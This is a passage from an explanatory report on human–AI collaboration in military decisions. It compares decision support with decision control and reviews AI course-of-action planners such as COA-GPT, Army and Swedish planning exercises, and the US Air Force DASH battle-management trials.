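# Human–AI collaboration and interaction in military decisions: decision support and decision control compared

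## What collaboration, interaction, decision support and decision control mean

Human–AI collaboration and human–AI interaction in military decision-making are the ways soldiers, staff officers and commanders work with artificial intelligence (AI) to understand a situation, choose a response and carry it out. Armed forces use AI to sort sensor data, draft plans, recommend targets, fire defensive weapons and fly aircraft. These uses all fall within command and control, the military term for the authority, people and procedures by which a commander directs forces. For example, a staff may develop several courses of action (candidate plans), test each one against what the enemy might do, and present the results to the commander, who chooses. Armed forces can use AI at any point in that process, or outside it in a weapon that has to respond before any staff could meet.

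Discussions of these systems often confuse how closely a person and a system work together with what the system is allowed to do without a person. The two may only exchange inputs and outputs, or they may share a task and adjust to each other as they go. Whichever way they work together, the system may be allowed only to advise, or it may be allowed to act unless someone stops it. A system that acts on its own may therefore work more closely with a person than one that only advises.

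### Interaction and collaboration

Human–AI interaction is any exchange between a person and an AI system, such as a query, an alert, an approval or an override. In *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021) describe its traditional form as "stimulus-response", in which a person gives an input and the machine applies fixed rules to return an output. They say that with AI, the machine remains an assistive tool but can also become a teammate.

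Human–AI collaboration is interaction in which the person and the system work on a shared task, depend on each other's contributions and adjust to each other. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) define it in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* as continuous joint work toward common goals. It differs from ordinary computer use because it is dynamic (roles shift as the situation changes) and bidirectional (information and proposals flow both ways before a decision).

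Gao and colleagues adopt three levels of human–AI teamwork from earlier work by Lee and others. At the lowest level, coordination, people and AI agents synchronise the timing of their tasks and their use of resources. Cooperation adds negotiation to settle conflicts between one member's goals and the group's needs. Collaboration adds shared authority, joint decisions over long periods, and rules and norms that the partners develop together. Each level takes longer to build than the one below it and copes better with disruption.

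Most current software does not reach the top rung. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 recent works on AI decision support in civilian fields such as medicine and policing and concluded that the systems remain largely passive. One system it discusses helps researchers sort interviews and online discussions into themes. It reduced mental effort, but its users still regarded it as a tool because it had little freedom to act and the interaction went only one way.

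Of the three parts of the definition, interdependence most clearly distinguishes a partner from a tool. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies study of AI in US military operations, gives the example of an infantry soldier who relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map. None of these is a team member, because none has interdependent capabilities or a shared understanding of the task. The study applies the same reasoning to several people who each report separately to an officer and receive their own orders, and does not consider them a team.

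Interdependence also comes in degrees. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) uses a scheme from psychology that distinguishes four. In pooled work, each member contributes without dealing with the others. In sequential work, one member must finish before the next can start. Reciprocal work goes back and forth between two members, and in intensive work all members act together as a unit. An image classifier that marks vehicles and passes them to an analyst is doing sequential work, which is interaction. If the analyst rejects a marking and the system then revises its search, producing new results that change where the analyst looks next, the work becomes reciprocal and starts to count as collaboration.

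Researchers use the terms inconsistently. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 experimental papers on "human-AI teams" and found five different arrangements. In one paper, the team was a person and a facial recognition system deciding whom to admit to a building. In another, two people and an AI flew a reconnaissance mission to take photographs. Findings from the first team may not apply to the second, so citing "teaming research" in general is weak support for any particular military design.

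The word "team" has critics too. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that it misleads users about what a machine can do, and he prefers terms such as "supertools" that make clear the person is in charge. *What, Why and When*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), asks whether armed forces should replace the word with "interaction" or "use". The National Academies committee conceded that current systems fall well short of good teammates but kept the metaphor, noting that soldiers have long worked with animals and that team members need not have equal authority or responsibility. A definition based on shared task, interdependence and mutual adjustment avoids most of this dispute because it depends on what the person and the machine do, whether or not the machine has feelings such as loyalty.

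Military writing is even less careful with these terms. It usually uses "human-machine teaming", which covers nearly everything. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide from a British and an American think tank, comes closest to an explicit distinction. It reserves "collaboration" for cognitive tasks, above all decision-making, and "teaming" for tasks in physical space. This distinction is based on the type of work, whereas the research definitions are based on the relation between person and machine. But the guide also includes mutual adjustment in its account of teaming, describing a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. For example, an operator's rules of engagement limit what a drone does, and the drone's classification of targets changes what the operator does next. Artillery, by contrast, does what the crew expects and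 gives them no new information to take into account.

Other texts draw the boundaries between these terms differently or not at all. The Atlantic Council's *Battlefield Applications for HMT* (2023) lists interaction as one of four elements of teaming. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief, uses interaction as the umbrella term. NATO C2COE (2025), the alliance's centre of excellence for command and control, uses "collaboration" where a person only checks the targets that a drone has recognised. A U.S. Army bulletin article uses "human-machine integration" instead, but notes that countless concepts define integration. No NATO or national doctrine appears to separate interaction from collaboration explicitly. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that doctrine should define the extent and type of human involvement, because ambiguity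 undermines trust in the systems. Until it does, readers have to check what the person actually does in each case, whatever term a text uses.

### Decision support and decision control

Decision support and decision control differ in what happens if the person does nothing. In decision support, the system informs or recommends, and no action is taken until a person decides. In decision control, the system selects an action and carries it out within limits that people set beforehand, unless a person stops it.

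The test needs care because a machine may do only some parts of a military task. The standard account, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each stage can run at any level from fully manual to fully automatic. In air defence, a radar finds an object, software classifies it, a person or machine chooses a response, and a launcher fires. The first two stages may be entirely automatic while a sailor still chooses the response and presses the button. Such a system is still decision support, even though it is highly automated. Decision control begins only when both selection and implementation are automated.

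An older ten-level scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, shows where the change occurs. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At levels 8 and 9 it informs the person less and less, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

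Level 5 is an approval design and level 6 is a veto design. If the person is silent, distracted or cut off, the action goes ahead under a veto design but not under an approval design. Approval designs therefore belong with decision support and veto designs with decision control, although the two screens may look similar to the operator. The version of the scale that Gao and colleagues reproduce nevertheless groups levels 5 and 6 together as "partial agent autonomy".

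A system can move between levels. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on US fighter aircraft leaves the pilot to fly until it detects an imminent crash into terrain. It then takes over the flight controls, exercising decision control for a few seconds. The National Academies credit it with saving several lives and add that it may make pilots complacent.

Military writers usually describe these positions with the image of a loop. A person is "in the loop" if the action waits for that person, "on the loop" if the person supervises and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if the system acts without any chance for a person to intervene. The first two correspond roughly to approval and veto. In human factors research, "out of the loop" also describes someone who is supposed to be supervising but has lost track of what the system is doing. A sailor whom the manual places on the loop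 can therefore be out of the loop in this second sense. The National Academies expect this to be common. People monitor reliable automation poorly, and other duties distract them, so an operator is least ready to take over in the rare case that requires it.

Approval designs can fail when people consent without exercising judgment. One cause is strong automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which later experiments have tried to measure in military tasks. Another is a lack of time, information or freedom to refuse. In either case consent becomes nominal approval, and the system works much like decision control with a short delay while it waits for a click. Peter Layton, in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, treats this as a matter of design. The interaction can give more weight to the human or to the machine,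 and he argues that designers should choose that balance deliberately, because otherwise the factors the machine can count may come to dominate.

### How the two distinctions combine

GCSP's *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence* mentions forms of interaction and levels of delegation separately, and the distinction holds when applied to particular systems. The examples below draw on a chapter by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, and on Combes's article on military education (2025), in *Educating Tomorrow's Leaders*.

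| | Decision support: nothing happens until a person decides | Decision control: the system acts unless a person stops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Interaction:** person and system exchange inputs and outputs | Ukraine's Avengers system produces target locations, and people verify them before use | The Goalkeeper naval system, in its autonomous mode, fires at incoming missiles |
| **Collaboration:** person and system share a task and adjust to each other | A planner and an AI system work through courses of action together | A drone searches an area by itself while a person watches for civilians and changes its flight |

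Avengers processes data from many sensors and, according to Combes, generates more than 12,000 target locations a week. Ukrainian doctrine requires people to verify these locations before anyone acts on them. Information flows mostly one way, from the system to the people who check its list, so the example belongs under interaction, although Combes describes it as a pattern of collaboration.

Goalkeeper is at the opposite end of the second distinction. Its crew uses the autonomous mode only on open water and against high-speed missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Once the mode is on, there is hardly any exchange between the crew and the gun. They do not collaborate in the sense of adjusting to each other, although marketing material might well call them a human-machine team.

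Van Diggelen and colleagues give course-of-action support as an example of a joint activity, in which the AI analyses the options, predicts risk and estimates collateral damage. Whether a product fits this description depends on how a staff uses it. A program that only prints three plans belongs in the cell above. The drone example is a design pattern, not a fielded system. The drone surveys an area at low altitude according to the operation plan and continues unless the person tells it otherwise. When civilians come into view, the person weighs the need for a thorough inspection against the civilians' privacy and either leaves the drone low or sends it higher. The drone's findings therefore affect the person's judgment, which in turn affects how the drone searches.

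The independence has limits. Kaushal and colleagues point out that full autonomy lacks the interdependence that defines their two terms, so a level 10 system, which disregards the person, cannot collaborate with anyone. A level 1 system offers nothing to collaborate with. Any combination is possible between those levels, but fewer are practical when time is short, because mutual adjustment takes longer than a single click.

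### The time budget

Van Diggelen and colleagues list three reasons an armed force might want machines that act without direct human control. The radio link may fail or the enemy may jam it. The pace may be too fast, as in cyber operations or defence against hypersonic missiles. There may also be too many machines for the available operators. In all three cases, operators may be unable to give a considered answer to a request for approval in time.

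The time budget is the time between detecting a situation and the last moment at which a response still works. An approval design fits within it only if

sensing + computing + human judgment + action ≤ time budget.

In a veto design, the person has to notice when the machine's response is wrong and stop it, but does not have to work out the right response. The person has only the time left after the machine has done its own work.

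An invented example shows the difference. A warship's radar detects a fast object. The system needs 18 seconds in total: 6 to establish a track, 2 to classify the object and choose an interceptor, and 10 for the interceptor to launch and reach it. An officer needs 10 seconds to judge whether to fire, but only 3 seconds to notice an obvious error and press a stop button.

| Time budget (invented) | Time left for the officer | Approval design (needs 10 s) | Veto design (needs 3 s) |
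|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 12 s | Works: 28 s in total | Works |
| 22 s | 4 s | Fails: 28 s in total | Works: 21 s in total |
| 19 s | 1 s | Fails | The system can fire in time, but the veto is empty |

In the middle row, the ship detects the object later, so approval comes 6 seconds too late, but the veto design still gives the officer a real opportunity to intervene. In the last row, only the machine can meet the deadline, and the officer would have too little time to use a stop button on the console.

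The calculation also shows that, in every row, the officer has the same number of seconds under a veto design as under an approval design. The designs differ in the officer's task and in what happens if time runs out. Under an approval design the weapon does not fire and the ship may be lost, while under a veto design it fires and may shoot down an airliner. Which is worse depends on the situation, which is much of the reason Goalkeeper's autonomous mode is for open water.

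The advantage of the veto depends heavily on the assumption that noticing an error takes 3 seconds. That is plausible for an error that stands out, such as a missile symbol on a known airliner's track. If the officer must check a transponder code and call the aircraft by radio, noticing the error takes as long as judging the whole case, and the advantage disappears. The National Academies' findings on monitoring suggest that the longer estimate will often be more accurate, because the officer may have been attending to something else. Five objects at once, at 10 seconds each, require 50 seconds from one officer, so an approval design that was comfortable in the first row becomes impossible.

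Many military decisions, however, allow hours or days, and for these, time pressure gives no reason to remove the approval step. Anyone who argues for decision control from "the speed of war" should therefore specify which decision they mean and how much time it allows.

### Prior control and real-time control

When there is too little time for any human contribution, people can still exercise control earlier. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, exercised before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, exercised while it unfolds. Prior control includes mission planning, rules of engagement, limits on area or target type, and the choice of examples a system learns from. Real-time control includes approving or vetoing a strike, or taking over a drone's steering.

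With real-time control, people can use everything known at the moment, if the system passes it on to them, but they may have no time to think. Prior control gives them plenty of time, but the further ahead they decide, the less they know about the circumstances in which the decision will take effect. The TNO team recommends making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping real-time control for late corrections. In the drone example, a commander could forbid low flight over civilians before the mission begins, and the drone would then follow that rule without further human input. The person who watches the video could still intervene if the rule turned out badly.

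It can be hard to say how much of a machine's action people decided in advance. A guided torpedo that hits its target carries out a choice that people made before launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain ship's acoustic signature leaves more to the machine, and an unmanned vessel that attacks any contact it classifies as a threat leaves still more. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that there is no sharp boundary between such cases and that experts have to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders. That freedom matters a great deal for meaningful human control, the standard that people must be able to understand, direct and correct a system well enough to answer for what it does.

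Soldiers may favour prior control for practical reasons. The TNO team put eight soldiers in a virtual reality exercise with dog-shaped robots that searched for victims after an explosion. Several said that human control mattered but should not mean approving many of the robots' activities. Participants also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. The robots were unarmed and the group was very small, so the exercise provides little evidence about weapons. It does show that having to approve actions can be a burden, which diagrams of approval designs omit.

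### Two meanings of "control"

The word "control" means something different in "decision control" than in "command and control", and the overlap can cause serious misreading. One example comes from a workshop that the Baltic Defence College held in Tartu, Estonia, on 18 and 19 February 2025. Thirteen organisations took part, including six military education institutions, the defence ministries of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and NATO's military headquarters in Europe. Combes, who works at the college, reports that the participants quickly agreed that command remains human and AI augments control.

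The participants used "command" to mean leadership, authority, responsibility and decision-making, and "control" to mean communication networks, information processing, and the planning and coordination of logistics. An AI system that augments control in this sense provides decision support by filtering reports, monitoring the battlefield or generating options, and a person then decides. A reader who took "control" in the formula to mean "decision control" would think it endorsed machines that act unless a person stops them, which is nearly the opposite of what the workshop intended.

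Combes supports the formula with a statement from NATO's command and control centre that, in the overall command cycle, "there are no plans to delegate the deciding phase to such systems". The statement is informative about intentions for headquarters, but it fits less well with a weapon like Goalkeeper, which in its autonomous mode selects a missile and fires. One can keep the formula by saying that the commander made the decision earlier, when ordering the crew to switch the mode on, but that reading depends wholly on prior control and so has the same problem as torpedoes and mines. The workshop cannot resolve the point, because it collected the professional opinion of invited institutions over two days and measured nothing. Even there, a presentation from the Swedish Defence University questioned whether traditional ideas of control might hinder future forces.

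The participants also saw a strain within the formula when a planning staff uses AI. A system can generate courses of action much faster than people can, but a commander must still examine each one's legality, risks and fit with the purpose of the operation. In Combes's paraphrase, one participant worried about whether commanders can evaluate what they should do as fast as AI can show them what they could do.

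## Army planning staffs working with AI planners

Planning an army operation can take days or weeks, so a staff has time to question an AI system, correct it and think again. If close human–AI collaboration works anywhere in military decision-making, it should work here. All the uses described below are decision support, because a commander approves a plan before anyone acts on it. However, an AI system can now produce a plausible plan in seconds, and a staff may adopt it before they understand it.

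### Where AI can enter the seven steps

U.S. Army staffs plan using the seven-step military decision-making process, which begins when a mission arrives and ends with written orders. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (2022), an article from the Army Research Laboratory and partner institutions, summarises the steps. The right-hand column below adds where AI could help.

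| Step | What people do | Where AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | Alert everyone involved, work out the time available, gather documents | Searching and summarising orders and manuals |
| 2. Mission analysis | Establish facts and assumptions, propose a mission statement | Drafting estimates and intelligence products |
| 3. Course of action development | Devise candidate plans | Generating plans from the mission, terrain and forces |
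| 4. Course of action analysis (wargaming) | Play each plan through against what the enemy could do | Playing the enemy, running simulations, raising awkward questions |
| 5. Comparison | Weigh the plans against each other | Scoring the plans on common measures |
| 6. Approval | The commander chooses | Presenting the options |
| 7. Orders production | Write the order and coordinate the units it affects | Drafting text, checking that the parts agree |

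The staff also checks whether each candidate plan can accomplish the mission within the available time, space and resources. Wargaming usually exposes weaknesses, so the staff changes the plan and plays it again. The 2022 article criticized the whole procedure for being slow, relying on rigid assumptions and having no place for AI guidance.

The Army has since begun to test AI at several of these steps. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College that compared a conventional staff of 14 students with a team of two students using AI agents, which were programs set up for particular jobs, such as preparing intelligence on the enemy and terrain or assembling the final briefing. Because the teams differed in both size and tools, the experiment can show whether AI saves labour, but not whether a staff of 14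 would plan better with agents than without them.

Another question is what the other 12 students would have learned. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from the Army Research Laboratory and an Army battle laboratory, argues that features of today's planning such as repetition and group discussion help commanders and staffs build a common understanding, and that attempts to add new technology often replace those features. If so, the staff would have come to understand the problem during some of the hours that AI saves in mission analysis.

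The same college has tried AI in the fourth step. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an experiment with large language models (AI systems that generate text) in staff wargaming and recommends it as a model for the wider Army. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a brigade staff that took a more cautious approach. The staff used AI mainly to keep its many documents consistent with each other, and much less to develop courses of action. Its executive officer also had an AI tool write pointed questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. He took those questions to a staff meeting, where people had to answer them.

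### How COA-GPT made and tested a plan

The best-documented attempt to automate the third step is COA-GPT, which Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built at the Army Research Laboratory. It used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, one of which could also read images. The researchers put everything the models needed into the instructions, a technique called in-context learning, instead of retraining either model.

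The system worked as follows:

1. The instructions told the model that it was a military commander's assistant and gave it short extracts from doctrine, including a list of forms of manoeuvre such as envelopment and frontal attack.
2. The user supplied the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its type and position. In some tests the user added a map image.
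3. The model returned a plan with a name, an explanation of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit. The command either sent the unit to a point, attacking whatever it met on the way, or told it to attack a particular enemy unit.
4. Software drew the plan as arrows on a map. A person could comment in ordinary language, and the model revised the plan.
5. Once the person approved the plan, the software ran it in a simulation several times and recorded the results.

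The simulation was a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. A force of 16 friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The enemy mostly held fixed positions by the crossings, and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol.

The score counted four kinds of event equally:

score = 10 × (units advancing over a bridge + enemy units destroyed − units retreating over a bridge − friendly units lost).

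Without any human feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than the earlier AI systems the researchers compared it with. Those systems used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and the best one had needed 112,000 simulated battles to train. COA-GPT needed only seconds to write a plan. Human feedback raised its average score and made the results more consistent, but the best version still scored 3.4% below a human expert.

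COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods, while destroying about as many enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because COA-GPT gave each unit a single command at the start, whereas the other systems and the human expert could change their commands throughout the battle. The comparison was therefore unfair to COA-GPT in one respect, but it also showed a weakness of plans that nobody adjusts once fighting starts.

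The score partly hides this weakness. In a hypothetical example, one plan gets 14 units across the river, destroys 14 enemy units and loses 8 of its own. Another gets 12 across, destroys 12 and loses 4. With no retreats, both plans score 200, although the first loses half the force and the second a quarter. A commander would want to see those losses before choosing, but a single number in the comparison step would hide them.

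*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) uses COA-GPT as a case study in a wider warning about relying on numbers in war. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, compares this reliance to the American use of enemy body counts in Vietnam. Units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors, and the totals could not measure the enemy's determination. He accepts that numerical measures have some use, citing an analysis of 752 battles in which force ratios and casualty estimates helped explain outcomes. The same literature also stresses morale, surprise and leadership, which a StarCraft II score leaves out.

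The evidence for collaboration is weaker than the improvement after feedback suggests. To keep the comparison consistent, the researchers gave the same two pieces of feedback on every plan. First, they told the model to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. Second, they told it to send only the scout unit to a particular bridge and to split the remaining ground forces into two groups that would advance on the enemy artillery. These instructions already contained much of a plan. The test shows that the model could follow corrections, but the person could not react to what the model proposed. The experiment therefore tested only interaction, as this report uses the term, although the design allowed collaboration.

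Each version produced five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times, for 50 runs per version. They note that the game is mostly deterministic, so most of the variation came from differences between the plans. Each average therefore rests on something closer to five independent results than 50, in one scenario and against an enemy that hardly reacted.

### What came after COA-GPT

COA-GPT's models date from 2023, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models could do. No single system has clearly replaced it. Military schools have started using general-purpose language models inside commercial products, and researchers have proposed larger systems built around such models. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) notes that AI designs that follow doctrine and support the entire planning cycle remain largely unexplored.

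Testing has also spread beyond a single game map. *MA-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for operational planning by language models. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* compares plans from AI agents with those that leading experts made during Locked Shields 2025, a NATO cyber defence exercise. The U.S. Air Force has tried machine-generated courses of action in air battle management. Cyber defence and air battle management differ from the work of an army headquarters in pace and available information, so success in them would not show that the same methods suit a ground campaign.

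### What happened in the War College wargames

The U.S. Army War College observed how people respond to an AI planner in two exercises in July 2025, which Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe in *AI Command and Staff*. Both exercises used Scale AI's Donovan, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

The later of the two exercises, on 18 July, was a wargame about the Pacific for officers on a course for theatre army staffs. Instructors discouraged the team from using AI at first because of problems in earlier experiments. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for solutions. Donovan's first plan looked sound, and the team built on it even though it ignored resource limits, which a staff should check when screening any course of action.

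About thirty minutes into play, the players realised that they lacked the resources for their plan. One of them still deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team's attachment to the plan delayed needed changes and nearly lost it the game. They describe this as anchoring, or staying too close to the first answer received. Automation bias then made the plan harder to abandon, because the player treated the system's approval as a reason to ignore the shortage.

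In the exercise on 1 July, Army strategists on their basic course drafted U.S. policy in response to a Chinese cyberattack. Donovan's first recommendation was aggressive, and the students ended with a much milder proposal. The lead facilitator then pointed out that nobody had considered Taiwan. The scenario did not mention it, the students left it out of their papers, and Donovan did not raise it.

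Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason abductively, which they define as inferring something useful about a situation without precedent. The AI's failure to mention Taiwan is weak support for such a broad claim. The students missed Taiwan too, which the facilitator linked to its having faded from the news. A language model responds to what people ask, so a different question might have brought Taiwan up. The exercise does show that a staff cannot rely on an AI system to notice what it has overlooked itself.

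The two exercises also differed in anchoring. The Pacific team stuck to Donovan's first answer, while the strategists moved well away from theirs. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential" and do not give the number of participants, so it cannot show how often either happens. The delay in the Pacific game is still instructive because the instructors had already tried an obvious remedy, keeping the AI out of the opening phase.

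They advise planners to think about a problem before putting it to an AI system, and to see the system fail in training before relying on it in operations. They also say that staff officers must "own" a plan because they will have to brief it and answer for the consequences. If using AI starts to weaken the officers' understanding, they should work without it until they understand the plan again. This would slow a staff down, but it gives them a practical test of understanding, which is whether an officer can explain, without referring back to the AI system, why the plan should work.

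### What Swedish officers found

The Swedish Defence University and its Norwegian counterpart ran a more structured comparison in June 2025 during Comprehensive Shield, a three-week exercise in Norway for master's students in military studies. According to the Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise* (2025), three teams worked on the same scenario. One used NATO's planning method without AI, another used it with AI, and the third used AI with an alternative method based on systems thinking and design.

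The NATO-method team with AI used the tool throughout and reported deeper insight into the problem, less mental strain and better support for decisions. The design team used it less because it did not fit the way its members worked. This suggests that an AI planner built around one procedure may favour that procedure, even where another would suit the problem better. But with only one team for each method, the exercise cannot separate the effect of AI from differences between the teams' members.

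A claim that AI support in this exercise produced courses of action three times faster should be treated as unconfirmed, because the university's account does not include that figure or any timings. It lists benefits to creativity, workload and the quality of support, any of which could improve without the team finishing sooner.

The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) adapted a language model to the Swedish method for planning under time pressure and tested it in two studies with a total of 71 participants. According to the trade site Nordic Defence Sector, participants found it useful for searching and summarising long documents, and several used it as a sounding board for ideas. They also had trouble writing good instructions, and many felt that checking the answers took too long. The tool was poor at reading maps, which is a serious handicap because ground plans depend heavily on terrain.

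These findings come from surveys, observation and group interviews, so they describe officers' experiences rather than the quality of their plans. They do show why a faster model doesn't necessarily make the staff faster. A model may write a plan in ten seconds, but the staff saves little time if two officers then spend the afternoon checking it.

### A finished plan or a planner that answers questions

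A system can give the staff a finished plan to accept or reject, or it can let them examine and change the plan as it develops. In a paper for NATO, the TNO researchers recommend that designers of the second kind of system make the person and the AI each able to observe, predict and direct the other. They also recommend that the two build a shared understanding and refine it in rounds.

For a planning staff, "observable" would mean that officers can see which facts and assumptions a plan depends on, and that the system has access to what the staff knows. "Predictable" would mean that each side has a fair idea of what the other will do next. For example, officers should know that moving a deadline will make the system reconsider the supply plan. "Directable" would mean that officers can correct part of a plan without starting again, and that the system can ask them for a missing fact or point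 out a conflict in their instructions.

In the Pacific wargame, full collaboration could have begun with an observable planner listing the transport and ammunition its plan assumed. An officer could then have corrected the amounts, and the system could have revised the plan before the team built on it. The correction might also have changed the officers' idea of what was possible.

McDowell and colleagues propose such a planner, which would develop and analyse plans at the same time. Officers could tell it to approach from another direction, forbid a route, or give more weight to avoiding casualties. They could also draw on a map or move units in a virtual sandbox, and the system would report how each change affected the risks. The researchers did not test this vision of future command. They also assume that the most capable AI will resemble an "alien" intelligence that people struggle to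 understand, which would make observability hard to achieve in the systems that armies would most want to use.

The rounds take time, and whether they are worth it depends on how often they catch a serious fault. Suppose that checking a finished plan takes 90 minutes. Working through a plan with the AI takes 140 minutes, including the final check. If a serious fault survives either process, the staff discovers it later and loses another 180 minutes redoing the work. All these figures are invented. If *p* is the chance that a fault survives in the finished plan and *q* is the chance that it survives the rounds, the average times in minutes are:

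- finished plan: 90 + 180*p*
- plan developed in rounds: 140 + 180*q*

The rounds save time on average only if *p* − *q* is greater than 50/180, or about 0.28. If they cut the chance of a surviving fault from 50% to 10%, the average time falls from 180 minutes to 158. If they cut it only from 20% to 10%, the average rises from 126 minutes to 158.

The calculation leaves out faults that nobody finds before the operation, which could do far more harm than losing three hours. It also leaves out the deadline. A headquarters with two days to plan can easily spare another 50 minutes, but one that must issue orders in two hours cannot complete the 140-minute process. It would have to shorten the rounds and focus on the few assumptions that could ruin the plan. FOI's participants were working with a method for planning under time pressure, which may be why the burden of checking stood out.

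### Does AI narrow the commander's options?

A commander can reject any option presented but is unlikely to choose one that was left out. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* raises the concern that AI systems, because they depend on historical data and set parameters, may encourage a narrow reading of the situation and reduce the variety of options. The commander would keep formal authority over the plan, but the system would already have determined part of the choice.

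COA-GPT shows how an ordinary design decision can cause this. Its instructions required each plan to differ significantly from the others, but every plan had to give each unit just one opening command, chosen from two types. The system could vary the bridges and targets, but it could not have a unit wait for another to succeed and then switch tasks. A commander looking at five COA-GPT plans would see five different sets of arrows and might not realise that the software had excluded any plan with a second phase.

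The main reply is that AI can examine many more possibilities than a staff can. The same article on AI and military decision-making accepts that such tools can assess a broader range of scenarios in less time, and McDowell and colleagues imagine staffs and AI analysing hundreds of friendly and enemy plans. This is an advantage when the plans differ in ways that matter, but a commander has less choice with 100 plans that all assume the same bridge will survive than with two plans that make different assumptions about it.

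A busy commander also needs a large number of plans cut to a short list. In a fictional scene that McDowell and colleagues include, an officer under attack receives three alternatives ranked by expected success and studies only the top two because their predicted success rates are much higher. This is sensible under fire, but it means that the ranking has removed an option, and if the prediction rests on a bad assumption, the officer has little chance to find out.

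Another reply is that human staffs narrow the options too. They have limited time, favour familiar methods and share blind spots, as the strategists did with Taiwan. So plans made with AI should be compared with what a real staff would have produced without it. The Swedish Defence University reported greater creativity, which somewhat supports the view that AI can widen a staff's thinking, but neither the university nor Wilcox and Metcalf provide a measure of how different the plans were. A useful experiment would have several staffs plan with and without AI, then ask independent officers, who did not know which plans had used AI, to judge how many distinct ideas were in each set.

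Until someone does that, the objection is strongest where an AI system supplies the first plan and also ranks the alternatives, because one mistaken assumption can affect every option the commander sees. It is weaker where the staff drafts its own plans and uses AI to find weaknesses in them, as the brigade's executive officer did with his list of questions. Even then, the staff needs someone to look for questions missing from the list, since Donovan never asked about Taiwan.

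## The US Air Force's DASH trials of AI battle-management tools

Air battle managers often have only minutes to plan, whereas an army staff may have days. They follow aircraft and other forces on screens, and when a target or an emergency appears, they work out which forces should deal with it and how. Since April 2025 the U.S. Air Force has tested AI tools for this work in a series of two-week trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Officials report that the software produced in seconds what took people 15 minutes. Most of their figures measure how fast the software generates options, and they have published much less about how quickly or how well a person then decides.

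### How the sprints work

The trials follow the Air Force's Transformational Model. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the model divides command and control into 52 decisions, including 13 for battle management that each lead into the next. Each of the three DASH trials in 2025 covered one decision. A larger trial in May 2026, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint (MASH), combined all three decisions.

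| Trial | Software teams | Operators | Decision tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Four companies, one military team | US and Canadian | "Perceive actionable entity": which actions are possible, permissible and desirable, from attack to rescue or resupply |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Six companies, one military team | US | "Match effectors": which available weapon system best suits an identified target |
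| DASH 3, September 2025 | Six companies, one military team | US, Canadian and British | "Generate battle courses of action": how to carry out an action, with routes, timing and supporting forces |
| MASH, May 2026 | Six companies, one military team | US Air Force and Space Force | All three decisions in sequence |

The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System team leads the trials, and the 805th Combat Training Squadron hosts them in Las Vegas. In DASH 2, programmers first watched crews work without AI, then built a small program for the chosen decision and tested it in 45-minute simulations. Operators often sat next to the programmers and told them what to fix. The scenarios are unclassified, so companies can take part without waiting months for security approval of their software.

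### What the Air Force reported

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the official account of DASH 1. Battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. Average decision time fell seven-fold with the software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Because the crews always used the software second, practice may explain some of the improvement, though probably not most of a seven-fold change.

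The official figures for DASH 2 are larger. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that AI tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. The tools were again about as accurate as people. In one case, about 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and officials said a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

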